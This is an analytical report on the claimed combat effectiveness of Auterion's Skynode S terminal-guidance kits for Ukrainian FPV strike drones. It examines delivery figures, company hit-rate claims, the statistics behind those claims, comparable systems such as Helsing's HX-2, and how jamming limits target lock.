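# Reported combat effectiveness of Auterion's AI terminal guidance in Ukraine

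## What Auterion's kits do and how many Ukraine has received

Auterion is a US-German software company that makes an operating system for drones and the small computers that run it. Since 2024 it has supplied Ukraine with computers that steer a strike drone into its target during the last part of the flight, after a human operator has picked the target. This is known as terminal guidance, and the company says it produces very high hit rates. The United States and, by several accounts, Germany have together paid for more than 80,000 units for Ukraine.

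Lorenz Meier, the chief executive, founded Auterion with Kevin Sartori in 2017. Magill (2024) noted in *Auterion’s Skynode S Counters Russian Jamming*, on the trade site DroneLife, that Meier had earlier created PX4, flight control software that many commercial and military drone makers use. The company has its headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, and its European base in Munich. Its announcement of a $130 million funding round also mentioned engineers in Zurich and staff in Kyiv (Auterion, 2025). Much of the public information about the product's record in Ukraine comes from the company itself, through Meier's interviews and press releases.

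The drones are mostly FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from the onboard camera. Both armies load them with explosives and fly them into vehicles and positions, so each drone attacks only once. The armies use them up in very large numbers, and Reuters reported that Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025 (Hunder and Balmforth, 2025).

Flying one of these drones by hand takes two radio links, one to send the pilot's commands and one to return video. Jamming is radio interference that cuts either link or the satellite navigation signal. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes portable Russian jammers that cover a few hundred metres around a valuable vehicle or position, so that a drone loses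 contact just as it closes in. Meier similarly told Magill that there was a jammer on every trench and every tank. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too, according to CSIS. Hills, trees and buildings also block radio waves, so a drone can lose its video as it descends towards its target even without jamming. Even when the video works, a signal delay can make a moving vehicle very hard to hit by hand.

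### The attack as the operator sees it

Auterion's Skynode S is a small unit that combines a flight controller, which keeps a drone stable and steers it, with a computer for analysing video. A Strike kit adds a camera and a radio module, according to *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (Katsimon, 2025), a summary of a Financial Times report. Auterion does not build the FPV drones, so the kit goes into another manufacturer's airframe.

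The operator first flies towards the target area by hand, like any other FPV drone pilot. When a target comes into view, the operator marks it on the video and switches the drone to terminal guidance. The software then tracks the marked object, a state called target lock, and steers the drone towards it even if it moves. Meier described these steps to Magill and said that an operator no longer has to be a skilled FPV pilot to hit something. Rozouvan (2026) gave the same sequence in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, written for the defence publication Janes. The drone is designed to continue on its own if the link fails after the lock, because the computer that steers it is on board and uses the drone's own camera. Auterion describes the locked drone as resistant to jamming.

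Auterion says its kits can track a moving target from up to one kilometre away, so terminal guidance covers only the end of a flight that may run to many kilometres. The operator still has to fly the drone within sight of a target, with the video working, and mark the target. The kit cannot save a drone that loses its link or is brought down by jamming before then.

A person chooses the target. CSIS explains that the Ukrainian military uses "last-mile navigation" (another name for terminal guidance) to mean the final approach after the operator has confirmed the target. Pavlov and Hunder, also for Reuters, reported Ukraine's position that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike. Meier has compared the level of automation to that of "fire and forget" missiles, for which a human sets the target, according to The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat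 use*. The comparison is also apt because the operator cannot correct the approach or call it off once the link is gone, so the human decision is made when the target is marked.

Auterion is one of many suppliers of AI-assisted drone guidance to Ukraine. Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine has fielded dozens of these systems, some of them in thousands of drones. A soldier's account of a drone locking on to a tank is therefore evidence about Auterion's Skynode only if the soldier or the reporter names the system.

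### Deliveries since 2024

Auterion (2024) announced the first combat use of Skynode S when it launched the product at the end of June 2024. It mentioned successful front-line engagements by Ukrainian customers and hundreds of test flights, but did not say how many engagements there had been or how many drones had taken part. That September, Meier told Magill that he could not provide precise details of the system's use in the war, though he called it "combat-proven".

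A year later, on 28 July 2025, Auterion (2025) announced the first large order, 33,000 Strike kits for Ukraine under a $50 million contract with the Pentagon. That is about $1,500 a kit if the whole sum went on kits, though the announcement does not break it down. Meier said that the company had previously shipped "thousands" of systems and that the new contract increased its support more than tenfold, which would put the earlier shipments below about 3,300.

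Katsimon, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that all 33,000 kits would arrive by the end of 2025, but Auterion said in its release only that shipments would begin within the year. When it announced its funding round in late September, Auterion described the deliveries as under way. The sources consulted do not include a date for the final delivery.

Meier presented the kits as components that Ukraine's existing drone industry could build into its own products, so someone still had to fit a delivered kit to an airframe before a soldier could fly it.

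The next order was for complete aircraft. On 13 July 2026, Auterion (2026) and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall announced that they had begun delivering 50,000 of Skyfall's Shrike FPV drones with Skynode S on board. *Auterion to equip 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones with precision guidance tech* (Sawers, 2026), published by the defence technology site Resilience Media, reports that Meier put the contract's value at roughly €90 million. That is about €1,800 per drone, including ground control stations and the running of the programme. Production was largely complete when the deliveries were announced, and shipping was the main task left.

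Auterion has said only that a European NATO country is paying for the order. Sawers's sources named Germany, as did a defence source who spoke to Rozouvan. Reuters had already reported this, citing one unnamed person, according to Breaking Defense's *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs*. Some of these reports may go back to the same person. The German defence ministry did not answer Breaking Defense's request for comment, but German funding would fit with Auterion's Munich team handling the order and with Rozouvan's report that Skynode S is combined with the Shrike in Germany.

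A company representative also told Breaking Defense that Auterion's earlier deployments to Ukraine totaled about 40,000 units. The 33,000 kits in the 2025 Pentagon contract and the few thousand systems before them would add up to over 35,000, so the representative's figure suggests that most or all of the Pentagon order had arrived by July 2026. The 50,000 Shrikes would bring the total to about 90,000.

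The most recent figure is from 24 November 2026, when Meier said that Skyfall and Auterion had delivered more than 50,000 drones with terminal guidance to Ukrainian units, according to InternetUA's *Компанії SkyFall та Auterion домовилися про спільне виробництво дронів у Німеччині* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the two companies' plan for a joint factory in Germany. He was speaking of drones that the two firms had supplied together, so it is most likely that the July order is complete and that the 40,000 earlier units are in addition to it.

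The 33,000 kits of 2025 equal less than 1% of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine planned to buy that year. The kit figures come almost entirely from Auterion, and the sources consulted contain no Ukrainian military count of kits received.

Even an exact count of the kits delivered would measure supply, not use. A kit can sit in a warehouse or go to a unit whose operators have not trained on it. A drone carrying Skynode S can crash on the way, or its operator can fly the last stretch by hand. Meier said in November that Ukrainian units rely on these drones every week, but he gave no number of flights and no results. A government's second, larger order may reflect good reports from the front or a wish to support Ukraine quickly with something a factory can produce in volume, and the announcements do not make clear which.

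The July 2026 release that introduces the Shrike version with Skynode S also lists targets that the Shrike has destroyed, including a Mi-8 helicopter and a TOS-1A rocket launcher. Nothing in the release connects those successes to Auterion's guidance, and deliveries under the new order had started only that week.

### What a hit rate counts

A hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of attempts, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt.

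In a hypothetical case, a unit launches 100 drones with terminal guidance. Forty never lock on to a target because they lose their link on the way, break down, or find nothing to attack before the battery runs low. The other 60 lock on, and 54 of them hit their target. The hit rate for the same flights is therefore 90% per lock (54 of 60) and 54% per launch (54 of 100).

The rate per launch is the share of drones that reach a lock multiplied by the rate per lock, here 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 (leaving aside any hits that operators score by hand). The rate per lock is the better measure of the guidance software, but a commander deciding how many drones to send needs the rate per launch. In the example, a hit takes about 1.9 drones on average, while someone who knew only the 90% figure would expect to need 1.1. One rate can also change without the other. If the same unit moves to a quieter part of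 the front, where 80 of its 100 drones reach a lock, it scores 72 hits with the same software, and its rate per launch rises by 18 percentage points.

This matters most when comparing guided drones with drones that pilots fly by hand. Manual attacks have no lock, so their success rate is usually measured in hits per launch. Comparing that rate with a guided drone's hits per lock leaves out the 40 lost guided drones but still counts the equivalent losses among manual drones.

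If jamming cuts the video before impact, which is the situation terminal guidance is meant for, the operator also cannot see whether the drone struck, and the unit needs another drone overhead to confirm the hit. A unit that counts only confirmed hits will then report a lower hit rate than it achieved, while one that leaves unobserved attacks out of the total may report a higher one.

A hit does not necessarily destroy the target, either. CSIS found that drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that a drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily at its weakest point. CSIS wrote that VGI-9, a widely used targeting system that is not Auterion's, brings the drone to the vehicle without guaranteeing a strike on the part that would destroy it, though the hit may still disable the vehicle. If some of the 54 hits in the example only damaged tanks that their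 crews later repaired, fewer than 54 targets would be destroyed.

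## The hit rates Auterion has claimed

The only hit rates for Skynode S in the sources consulted date from its launch in summer 2024, and all trace back to Auterion or Meier. The company claimed a success rate of over 90%, and Meier put it at 100% for the first deployments.

### The figures from the launch

In its launch release of 27 June 2024, Auterion (2024) wrote that Skynode S was "boosting success rates from 20% to over 90%". The company did not define success or explain where either number came from. It also mentioned the hundreds of test flights and the front-line engagements, but did not connect them to the percentages. In another version of the release, dated 28 June on its website, Auterion (2024) used largely the same text without the percentages and promised only "unprecedented accuracy and success rates". It is unclear which version came first.

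Trade publications repeated the number within days. The Defense Post's *Auterion Unveils Drone Tech That Can Bypass Enemy Jamming*, published on 1 July, reports the developer's claim that drones with Skynode S can destroy a target "up to 90 percent of the time". This wording changes Auterion's minimum to a maximum and replaces its undefined "success" with the destruction of the target. The article also quotes an interview that Meier gave to Breaking Defense. That interview, which Argentina's defence university reposted as UNDEF's *Skynode S*, contains no hit rate, so the 90% probably came from the release. DroneDJ's *The anti-jamming tech helping Ukraine combat drones at the cost of smartphones* (2024) kept the original "from 20% to over 90%" and credited the company. Neither article adds any evidence, so together with the release they amount to one claim.

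According to The Decoder, Meier said that the guided drones had hit 100% of the time in their initial deployments in Ukraine, compared with 20 to 40% for manually flown drones that lose their connection because of jamming. He expected the rate to fall but remain well above that of drones without the guidance. The Decoder lists Auterion and Forbes as its sources. Neither version of the release mentions 100%, so the figure probably came from Forbes.

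It is also uncertain whether the 100% comes from combat. In the summary at the top of another copy of the article, The Decoder writes that the perfect score was achieved "in tests", but the text below refers to initial deployments in Ukraine. A test might involve a friendly vehicle on a training ground, with nobody shooting at the drone or hiding from it.

Meier's 100% and the company's "over 90%" could both be true. They may describe the same flights, with the release worded more cautiously, or the company's figure may be a forecast that allows for the decline Meier expected. When Meier called the system "combat-proven" in his September interview with Magill, he gave no percentage.

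### What the figures leave out

None of these accounts gives the number of attempts, the units that flew the drones, the kinds of target or the conditions. Any of these could change the rate considerably. Breaking Defense's article, as UNDEF reposted it, explains that computers find it harder to recognise objects that are camouflaged, partly hidden, poorly lit or moving. Meier said in the same interview that Auterion's tracker could follow a target that moved or turned, and that there had been setbacks during six months of intense work. If the first attacks were mostly on parked vehicles in open fields, a perfect hit rate would be weak evidence of how well the system hits a tank driving along a tree line.

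The accounts also don't make clear whether Meier was counting launches or target locks. A rate of 100% per launch would mean that no drone was lost before locking on, so he much more likely meant the share of drones that hit after locking on.

The rate for manual drones is similarly ambiguous. The Decoder's wording could mean that 20 to 40% of all manually flown drones hit when jamming is common, or that 20 to 40% of those that lost their link did. On the first reading, the comparison probably counts guided drones from lock but manual drones from launch. If six in ten guided drones reached a lock, as in the hypothetical unit described earlier, a hit rate of 100% per lock would be 60% per launch. Guided drones would then be 1.5 to 3 times as successful as manual ones, compared with 2.5 to 5 times if Meier's figures are taken at face value. The second reading makes the comparison fairer, because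 both groups have got close to a target. But it covers only attacks in which jamming cut the link, and the advantage would presumably be smaller where the pilot keeps a clear picture to the end.

The release uses only the lower end of Meier's range, 20%, as its starting point. Raising the hit rate from 20% to 90% multiplies the number of hits by 4.5, while raising it from 40% multiplies them by 2.25.

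### How much a perfect record can show

How much a 100% hit rate shows about a system depends on the number of attacks. If every attack has the same chance *p* of hitting, independent of the others, the chance that all *n* attacks hit is *pⁿ*. A drone with a true hit rate of 80% would therefore hit every time in about a third of series of five attacks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The same formula gives the lowest true hit rate reasonably compatible with a perfect record. By a common convention, this is the value of *p* at which a perfect series would occur only 5% of the time. Solving *pⁿ* = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*), the one-sided 95% lower bound.

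| Attacks, all of them hits | Lower bound on the true hit rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |

The *n* behind Meier's statement is unknown. By this standard, it would take 29 hits in a row to support a claim of "over 90%". A single miss would lower the bound considerably, to about 78% for 19 hits out of 20. Much less data would support Meier's more modest expectation that guided drones would keep doing better than manual ones, provided he counted both kinds of drone in the same way. Four hits out of four already put the lower bound above 40%.

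Real attacks are rarely independent. If one crew flies ten drones against vehicles on the same road on the same afternoon, the attacks share the same light, weather and jamming, so they provide less information than ten attacks spread along the front. The first users of a new system may also be unusually skilled, or have the manufacturer's engineers helping them. The formula cannot correct for this, because the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample. A company also chooses when to publish, and it has more incentive to mention its hit rate while the record is perfect than after the first few misses. This is another reason to expect later results to be lower, as Meier did.

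If the figure came from the test flights, the sample may have been much larger. Two hundred hits in a row would put the lower bound at 98.5%. That would be good evidence that the software can follow a marked object and steer into it, but it would not show how often the software succeeds when an enemy is trying to stop it.

### Announcements in 2025 and 2026

By July 2025 Auterion had shipped thousands of systems to Ukraine, so its customers could have collected far more results than in June 2024, but the sources consulted contain no updated hit rate. When Auterion announced the Pentagon contract that month, it described the kits as extensively proven in combat and "significantly increasing mission effectiveness", but gave no number. In its funding announcement in September 2025, Auterion used the phrase "battle-proven" in a passage about Skynode X, a different product from the Skynode S in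 the strike kits.

Auterion (2026) also gave no hit rate in its July 2026 release on the largest order, for 50,000 Shrikes, though it promised operators precision against moving and evasive targets. The company representative whom Rozouvan quoted gave none either, and there is none in Sawers's report on Meier's blog post about the order. Later that month, in an interview on the same site, *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy* (Biggs, 2026), Meier put the company's total for the year at more than 100,000 systems, which is again a measure of volume.

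The July release lists targets that the Shrike destroyed before deliveries of its guided version began. The list, which Breaking Defense attributes to Skyfall, includes the Mi-8 helicopter, the TOS-1A, armoured vehicles, artillery and electronic warfare systems. The companies value the destroyed equipment at hundreds of millions of dollars in total. The representative told Rozouvan that Skynode S turns each Shrike "from a manually flown FPV" into a precision-guided weapon, so pilots presumably scored most or all of those hits by hand.

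The list would not give a hit rate for the ordinary Shrike either, because it leaves out the drones that missed. A destroyed rocket launcher would add one entry whether the unit used one drone or thirty. If anything, the record makes the effect of the new guidance harder to see, because the Shrike was already effective in some pilots' hands. A future list of targets destroyed by the guided version would have to be compared with what the same units achieved without it.

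### The estimate of 23,000 to 26,000 interceptions

One much larger number is a projection, not a battlefield result. When the Pentagon order became public in July 2025, Khomenko wrote in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine’s Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*, for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, that the kits could lead to the interception of approximately 23,000 to 26,000 enemy drones. The calculation multiplies the 33,000 kits by an effectiveness of 70 to 80%, which gives 23,100 to 26,400. At 90%, Khomenko added, the number could exceed 29,000.

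Khomenko's rate of 70 to 80% is a projection for kits that Ukraine had not yet received. Khomenko called it conservative but gave no source for it. It may be a cautious version of Auterion's own 90%, but the company claimed that rate for attacks on ground targets, which is a different task from hitting a long-range drone in flight.

The calculation also depends on every kit being fitted to an aircraft that takes off and finds an enemy drone. If only 60% of the kits reached a target lock, the same 70 to 80% hit rate would produce about 13,900 to 15,800 interceptions.

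It is doubtful that most of the kits were meant for interceptors. Khomenko did write that their primary role would be defence against long-range strike drones, and RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost*, which cites the Financial Times, also describes them as primarily for interceptor drones. But the same article explains how the kits turn ordinary FPV drones into AI-based weapons, and Auterion's release called them "strike kits" and did not mention interceptors. According to The Decoder, Meier said in 2024 that the system might soon be able to destroy drones in the air, but in July 2026, a year after the order, Biggs still described the company's move into interceptors as new.

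### Secrecy and repeat orders

Auterion has good reasons to publish little. A table of hit rates by target and sector of the front would show Russian forces where the guidance performs badly and which countermeasures work. The detailed results also come from Ukrainian units, which may not allow a supplier to release them. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for why Auterion has not published the total number of attempts or said whether it counts launches or locks. Those details would be of little use to an enemy, and outsiders cannot check the published percentages without them.

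Meier's account is more credible because he volunteered that the first results would not last and admitted to setbacks. A large improvement is also plausible, since jamming tends to cut a manual drone's link just before impact. Auterion's customers could compare its claims with what they saw at the front, so the company might have lost business if it had exaggerated wildly.

Auterion has gained business since the early shipments, including the orders for 33,000 kits and 50,000 Shrikes. In September 2026, dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026) reported that production had started on more than 5,000 longer-range attack drones for Ukraine, which the German government had ordered from Auterion's joint venture with the Ukrainian manufacturer Airlogix. The venture said it expected follow-on orders, and Meier described the systems as tested and proven. In November,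 Auterion and Skyfall agreed to set up another joint venture to build Shrikes in Germany, according to hartpunkt's *Auterion und SkyFall wollen Shrike-Strike-Drohnen nun auch in Deutschland fertigen* (2026).

Governments that support Ukraine can ask its armed forces for information that the public never sees. If Skynode S had failed regularly at the front, these governments would probably have heard about it before paying for tens of thousands more. The orders are therefore some evidence that the product works well enough to be useful.

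They are much weaker evidence for a particular hit rate, because a guided drone can be worth buying at far less than 90%. Sawers noted that the guided Shrike costs more than Ukraine's cheapest manually flown drones. Suppose it costs twice as much, and a manual drone hits on 20% of launches. Each hit then takes five manual drones on average. The guided drone matches that cost per hit if it succeeds on 40% of launches, since two and a half drones at double the price cost the same as five. At 50% it costs less per hit, so a well-informed buyer might place the same order at 50% as at 90%.

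The buyers also had other aims. Foreign governments paid for the large orders, but Ukrainian soldiers fly the drones, so the governments do not directly suffer if the drones perform poorly. The United States paid for the first large order and Germany reportedly paid for the second, so the orders look more like similar choices by two governments than a repeat purchase by one satisfied customer. Meier told dpa-AFX that Germany now also had a production line for making affordable precision weapons in large numbers, which would appeal to a government rebuilding its own forces. The 5,000 drones from the Airlogix venture are different aircraft, including one model with a range of up to 1,500 kilometres, so that order is weak evidence of how often a small FPV drone hits a tank.

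Orders would be stronger evidence if they came from Ukrainian brigades that were spending their own limited budgets and could choose among the dozens of guidance systems in use. Auterion had Ukrainian customers in 2024, and The Decoder reported that the company offered them Skynode S at a special "Ukraine Aid" price. The sources consulted do not show how many ordered again.

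## Success rates reported for comparable drones

The sources consulted contain more success rates for terminal guidance in general, and for other companies' systems, than for Skynode. Most of these rates are 70 to 80%, somewhat below Auterion's "over 90%". The main exception is the HX-2, a German drone that hit its target almost every time in trials but in only 5 of 14 evaluated missions in Ukraine.

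### The CSIS estimate

In a 2025 study, CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but CSIS gives no number of flights for either range. The two guidance systems for FPV drones it describes in detail are VGI-9 and a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Neither is made by Auterion, so the estimate does not measure the performance of Auterion's Skynode.

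CSIS described the improvement as three to four times, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated that figure. It is correct only for the top of the manual range, since 70 to 80% is 3.5 to 4 times 20% but seven to eight times 10%. Front-line operators also told CSIS that the manual success rate is 10 to 15% for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%. The benefit of guidance therefore depends heavily on the skill of the pilot who would otherwise fly manually.

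| Success rate by hand | Improvement if guidance achieves 70% | Improvement if guidance achieves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 times | 8 times |
| 15% | 4.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 20% | 3.5 times | 4 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

Using an ordinary pilot's hit rate as the baseline can overstate the benefit of guidance if an army gives its first guided drones to its best crews. Suppose a crew that hits 50% of the time by hand reaches 75% with guidance. Its hit rate has risen by half, but it would appear to have risen fivefold if compared with an ordinary pilot's 15%. Auterion's baseline of 20% is also close to the ordinary pilot's rate. Even if drones with Skynode did hit 90% of the time, a skilled pilot who hits 30% to 50% of the time by hand would improve by a factor of 1.8 to 3, not the 4.5 that the company's figures imply.

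It is also unclear whether CSIS's two ranges count attempts in the same way. The manual figures are for missions, so they should include drones lost on the way, but CSIS calls the guided figure a "target engagement success rate", which might exclude drones lost before they attack. CSIS also reports that guidance often reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. If one hit is enough, eight or nine drones per target means a success rate of 11 to 13% per launch, which agrees with the manual figures. One or two per target means 50 to 100%, which is consistent with 70 to 80% per launch but also with a noticeably lower rate.

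In The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), a captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians said that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. They were talking about such weapons in general, not Skynode. Their view may be compatible with CSIS's estimate if a skilled pilot with clear video aims better than the software but loses that advantage when jamming cuts the picture.

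### Other manufacturers' figures

The Fourth Law sells a roughly $70 guidance module for FPV drones. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said that one brigade using the company's products had raised its drones' hit rate from 20% to 80%, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. He called the results preliminary, and the article does not name the brigade or give the number of flights. CSIS also interviewed Azhnyuk for its study, so his figures and the CSIS ranges may rest partly on the same evidence.

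Azhnyuk attributed much of the progress to software that recognises a vehicle as it passes through shadows or behind trees. Simpler software follows a patch of pixels and can lose the target when the light changes. The brigade's results therefore depend on how The Fourth Law's tracker works and do not measure how well Auterion's performs.

Two American manufacturers have claimed similar rates. DroneXL (2026) reported that a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a small drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70% with terminal guidance. Ryan Tseng, the president of Shield AI, said that munitions using his company's Hivemind software hit 75% of the time or more in real conflicts, according to Trimble (2026) in *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. Tseng compared this rate with that of satellite-guided munitions,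 which he said had fallen below 5% because of jamming, rather than with that of FPV drones flown by hand. Neither company's figure includes Skynode.

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst who wrote the 2025 study, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. She told the Kyiv Independent that war is also a business and that a company needs an advantage to sell if it wants to compete. Individual figures may still be accurate, but agreement between manufacturers is weak confirmation because they all gain from a high number and none of these claims comes with a count of attempts. The same caution applies to her study's estimate, to the extent that manufacturers supplied it.

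Another problem is that soldiers often report numbers of strikes instead of hit rates. In *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026), the deputy commander of a Ukrainian special forces unit, call sign Chicago, says his unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it once did in a week. The unit flies the Hornet, another drone from a Schmidt-backed company. He credits better tactics, more experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and faster decisions as well as the drone. The Hornet is also available in large numbers, and a unit that launches seven times as many drones at the same hit rate will score seven times as many hits.

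Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the summer of 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026), and a source told Janes that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance. These numbers are good evidence that Ukrainian units find such guidance useful, but they don't show the hit rate of either the Hornet or Skynode.

### The Helsing HX-2 in trials and combat

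Among the drones in the sources consulted, only the HX-2 has counted results from both trials and combat. Helsing, a Munich company that competes for German drone orders, makes it. It weighs 12 kg and has a range of up to 100 km, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, and its crew launches it from a catapult. It is designed to finish its attack without a radio link once the operator has confirmed the target.

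Helsing (2026) said in January that the HX-2 had consistently achieved hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya. In one German trial in October 2025, it hit its target in all 17 launches, according to leaked results reported by UNITED24 Media. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, 15 of 17 drones (88%) attacked successfully and the other two narrowly missed, according to UNITED24 Media, citing Axios.

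The figures from Ukraine are much lower. The HX-2 reached its target in 5 of 14 evaluated missions (36%), according to *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), ECCI's repost of a POLITICO article based on internal German defence ministry information. Militarnyi, summarising the German newspaper Die Welt, traced the same count to a Ukrainian document submitted to the ministry.

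Helsing replied that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates are not unusual in combat. The company is right that 14 missions are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. With 5 hits in 14 missions, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 65%, so the true rate could have been a little over half.

The sample is still large enough to rule out a success rate close to that of the trial. If each mission had an independent 90% chance of success, five or fewer hits would occur in about one of every 800,000 sets of 14 missions. Even with a 70% chance, it would happen less than 1% of the time. The missions were probably not independent, since one fault in a batch of drones can spoil several flights, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 17 out of 17 and 5 out of 14.

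According to ECCI, most of the failures came from technical problems, such as unstable video and difficulty acquiring targets, rather than from Russian countermeasures. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly close to identify a target and lost drones before they could strike. Defence24 also blames Russian jamming for the low rate, which conflicts with POLITICO's account. Officials and company representatives responded that the data came from an earlier configuration of the drone.

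It is doubtful whether the 14 missions tested terminal guidance. The Kyiv Post summarised a Bloomberg report on a German defence ministry presentation, seen by Bloomberg and dated November 2025, about Helsing's drones for Ukraine. According to the presentation, the drones lacked the AI components they needed for terminal guidance, and only 25% of the HX-2s in one regiment's front-line tests could launch. Helsing rejected many of the findings, including the high failure rate at launch, and a ministry spokeswoman said that the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the presentation. If the drones in the 14 missions also lacked those components, the 36% is the success rate of drones that pilots steered by hand to the end.

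*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, describes a mission that failed long before terminal guidance could begin. A reporter joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. The crew had chosen a day with a good forecast, but the motor did not start on the first attempt, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It took off on the second attempt, but then the sky clouded over, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew aborted the mission. On its next deployment, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck, and a reconnaissance drone filmed the strike. That is one hit in two launches, or one in one if only attacks that reached their final stage are counted.

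Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had so far flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and did not answer a question about the drone's current hit rate. The crew's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, said that Helsing's older and simpler HF-1 had also performed poorly at first, but that it hit more than 50% of its targets in the Pokrovsk area after the company improved it.

Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade have reported much better results with the HX-2. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises a video by the state-owned UNITED24 Media in which they said that about 80% of the drones they launched hit their target. They blamed the rest on faulty catapult launches or severe signal loss. By that account, nearly 100% of the drones that locked on hit their target. The summary doesn't give the number of launches, and a state outlet has little reason to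 show soldiers criticising a donated weapon. Still, the drone may have improved since the 14 missions, as the HF-1 did.

By the autumn of 2026, the sample should have been large enough to estimate the HX-2's hit rate. Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, according to an industry source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*. A hit rate based on even 1,000 recorded missions would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. But the figure that Helsing gave Rozouvan, a "100% strike rate" over three weeks in Portugal, again came from a trial. According to 24 Канал, analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express cautioned that the claims about the drone's use at the front are hard to verify independently.

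The HX-2 and a competitor, Stark's Virtus, both passed live-fire tests in another German military trial in November 2026. The procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026).

### Why these rates do not transfer to Skynode

A hit rate depends on the whole weapon and the people using it. The HX-2 is a complete aircraft with its own launcher, camera and data link, whereas Skynode S is only one component of a drone. A jammed catapult or a camera without zoom is therefore no evidence against Skynode S, which has no catapult and may be paired with a different camera. The HX-2 also flies much farther than most small FPV drones, so it has more time to run into bad weather or lose its link before the operator finds a target.

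Good results from other systems can't be assumed for Auterion's either. The Fourth Law's software may track a vehicle behind trees better or worse than Auterion's does, and the brigade that tested it may have faced less jamming or easier targets than the units with Skynode. Skynode S itself may not have a single hit rate, since a kit that a small workshop fits to its own drone could perform quite differently from the same computer in a Shrike.

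The HX-2 is still a reason for caution about test results. The New York Times described a field demonstration in which a drone with guidance from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics repeatedly closed in on a moving car, whatever the driver did. But the car was slow and alone, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way. Meier's 100% figure would need the same caution if it came from test flights.

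## Jamming and the use of target lock at the front

Soon after the launch of Skynode S, Meier said that its terminal guidance "can't be jammed". This is largely true once a drone has locked on to a target. Before that, it depends on its radio links like any other FPV drone, and Russian jammers can break those links before the operator finds a target. Ukrainian users and developers gave mixed reports of target lock in early 2025 and better ones in 2026, but they either used another company's product or did not name theirs. Their accounts show how Ukrainian units use this kind of guidance, but they don't establish how well Auterion's version performs.

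### What the claim covers

The Defense Post took the quotation from Meier's interview with Breaking Defense, in which he was talking only about terminal guidance. In that narrow sense, his claim follows from the design, because a locked drone needs no radio link or satellite navigation signal that a jammer could block.

An unjammable drone may still miss, because its software can lose the target or switch to another object. Footage from January 2024, described in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), shows a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Lancet's makers seem to have fixed such faults since, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of a *Forbes* article by the technology journalist David Hambling.

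How much the immunity helps depends on where the jamming happens. Meier told Magill that jamming was "somewhat local", with jammers on individual trenches and vehicles, so a drone would lose its video only when it got close. By then the operator should have had time to mark the target.

CSIS supports part of this account, putting the reach of the portable jammers around valuable equipment at roughly 200 to 300 metres. An operator who locked on at Auterion's claimed maximum of one kilometre would do so 700 to 800 metres before the drone reached the jammed area. The margin may be much smaller in practice. CSIS reports that drones' target recognition software used to work from about 300 metres and now works from an average of one kilometre in combat. An operator who could lock on only from 300 metres would have almost no time to do so before the drone reached the jammed area.

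### Losing the link before the lock

CSIS describes a second kind of Russian jamming, which uses large generators and specialised equipment to cover much wider areas. A drone can enter one of these areas long before its target comes into view.

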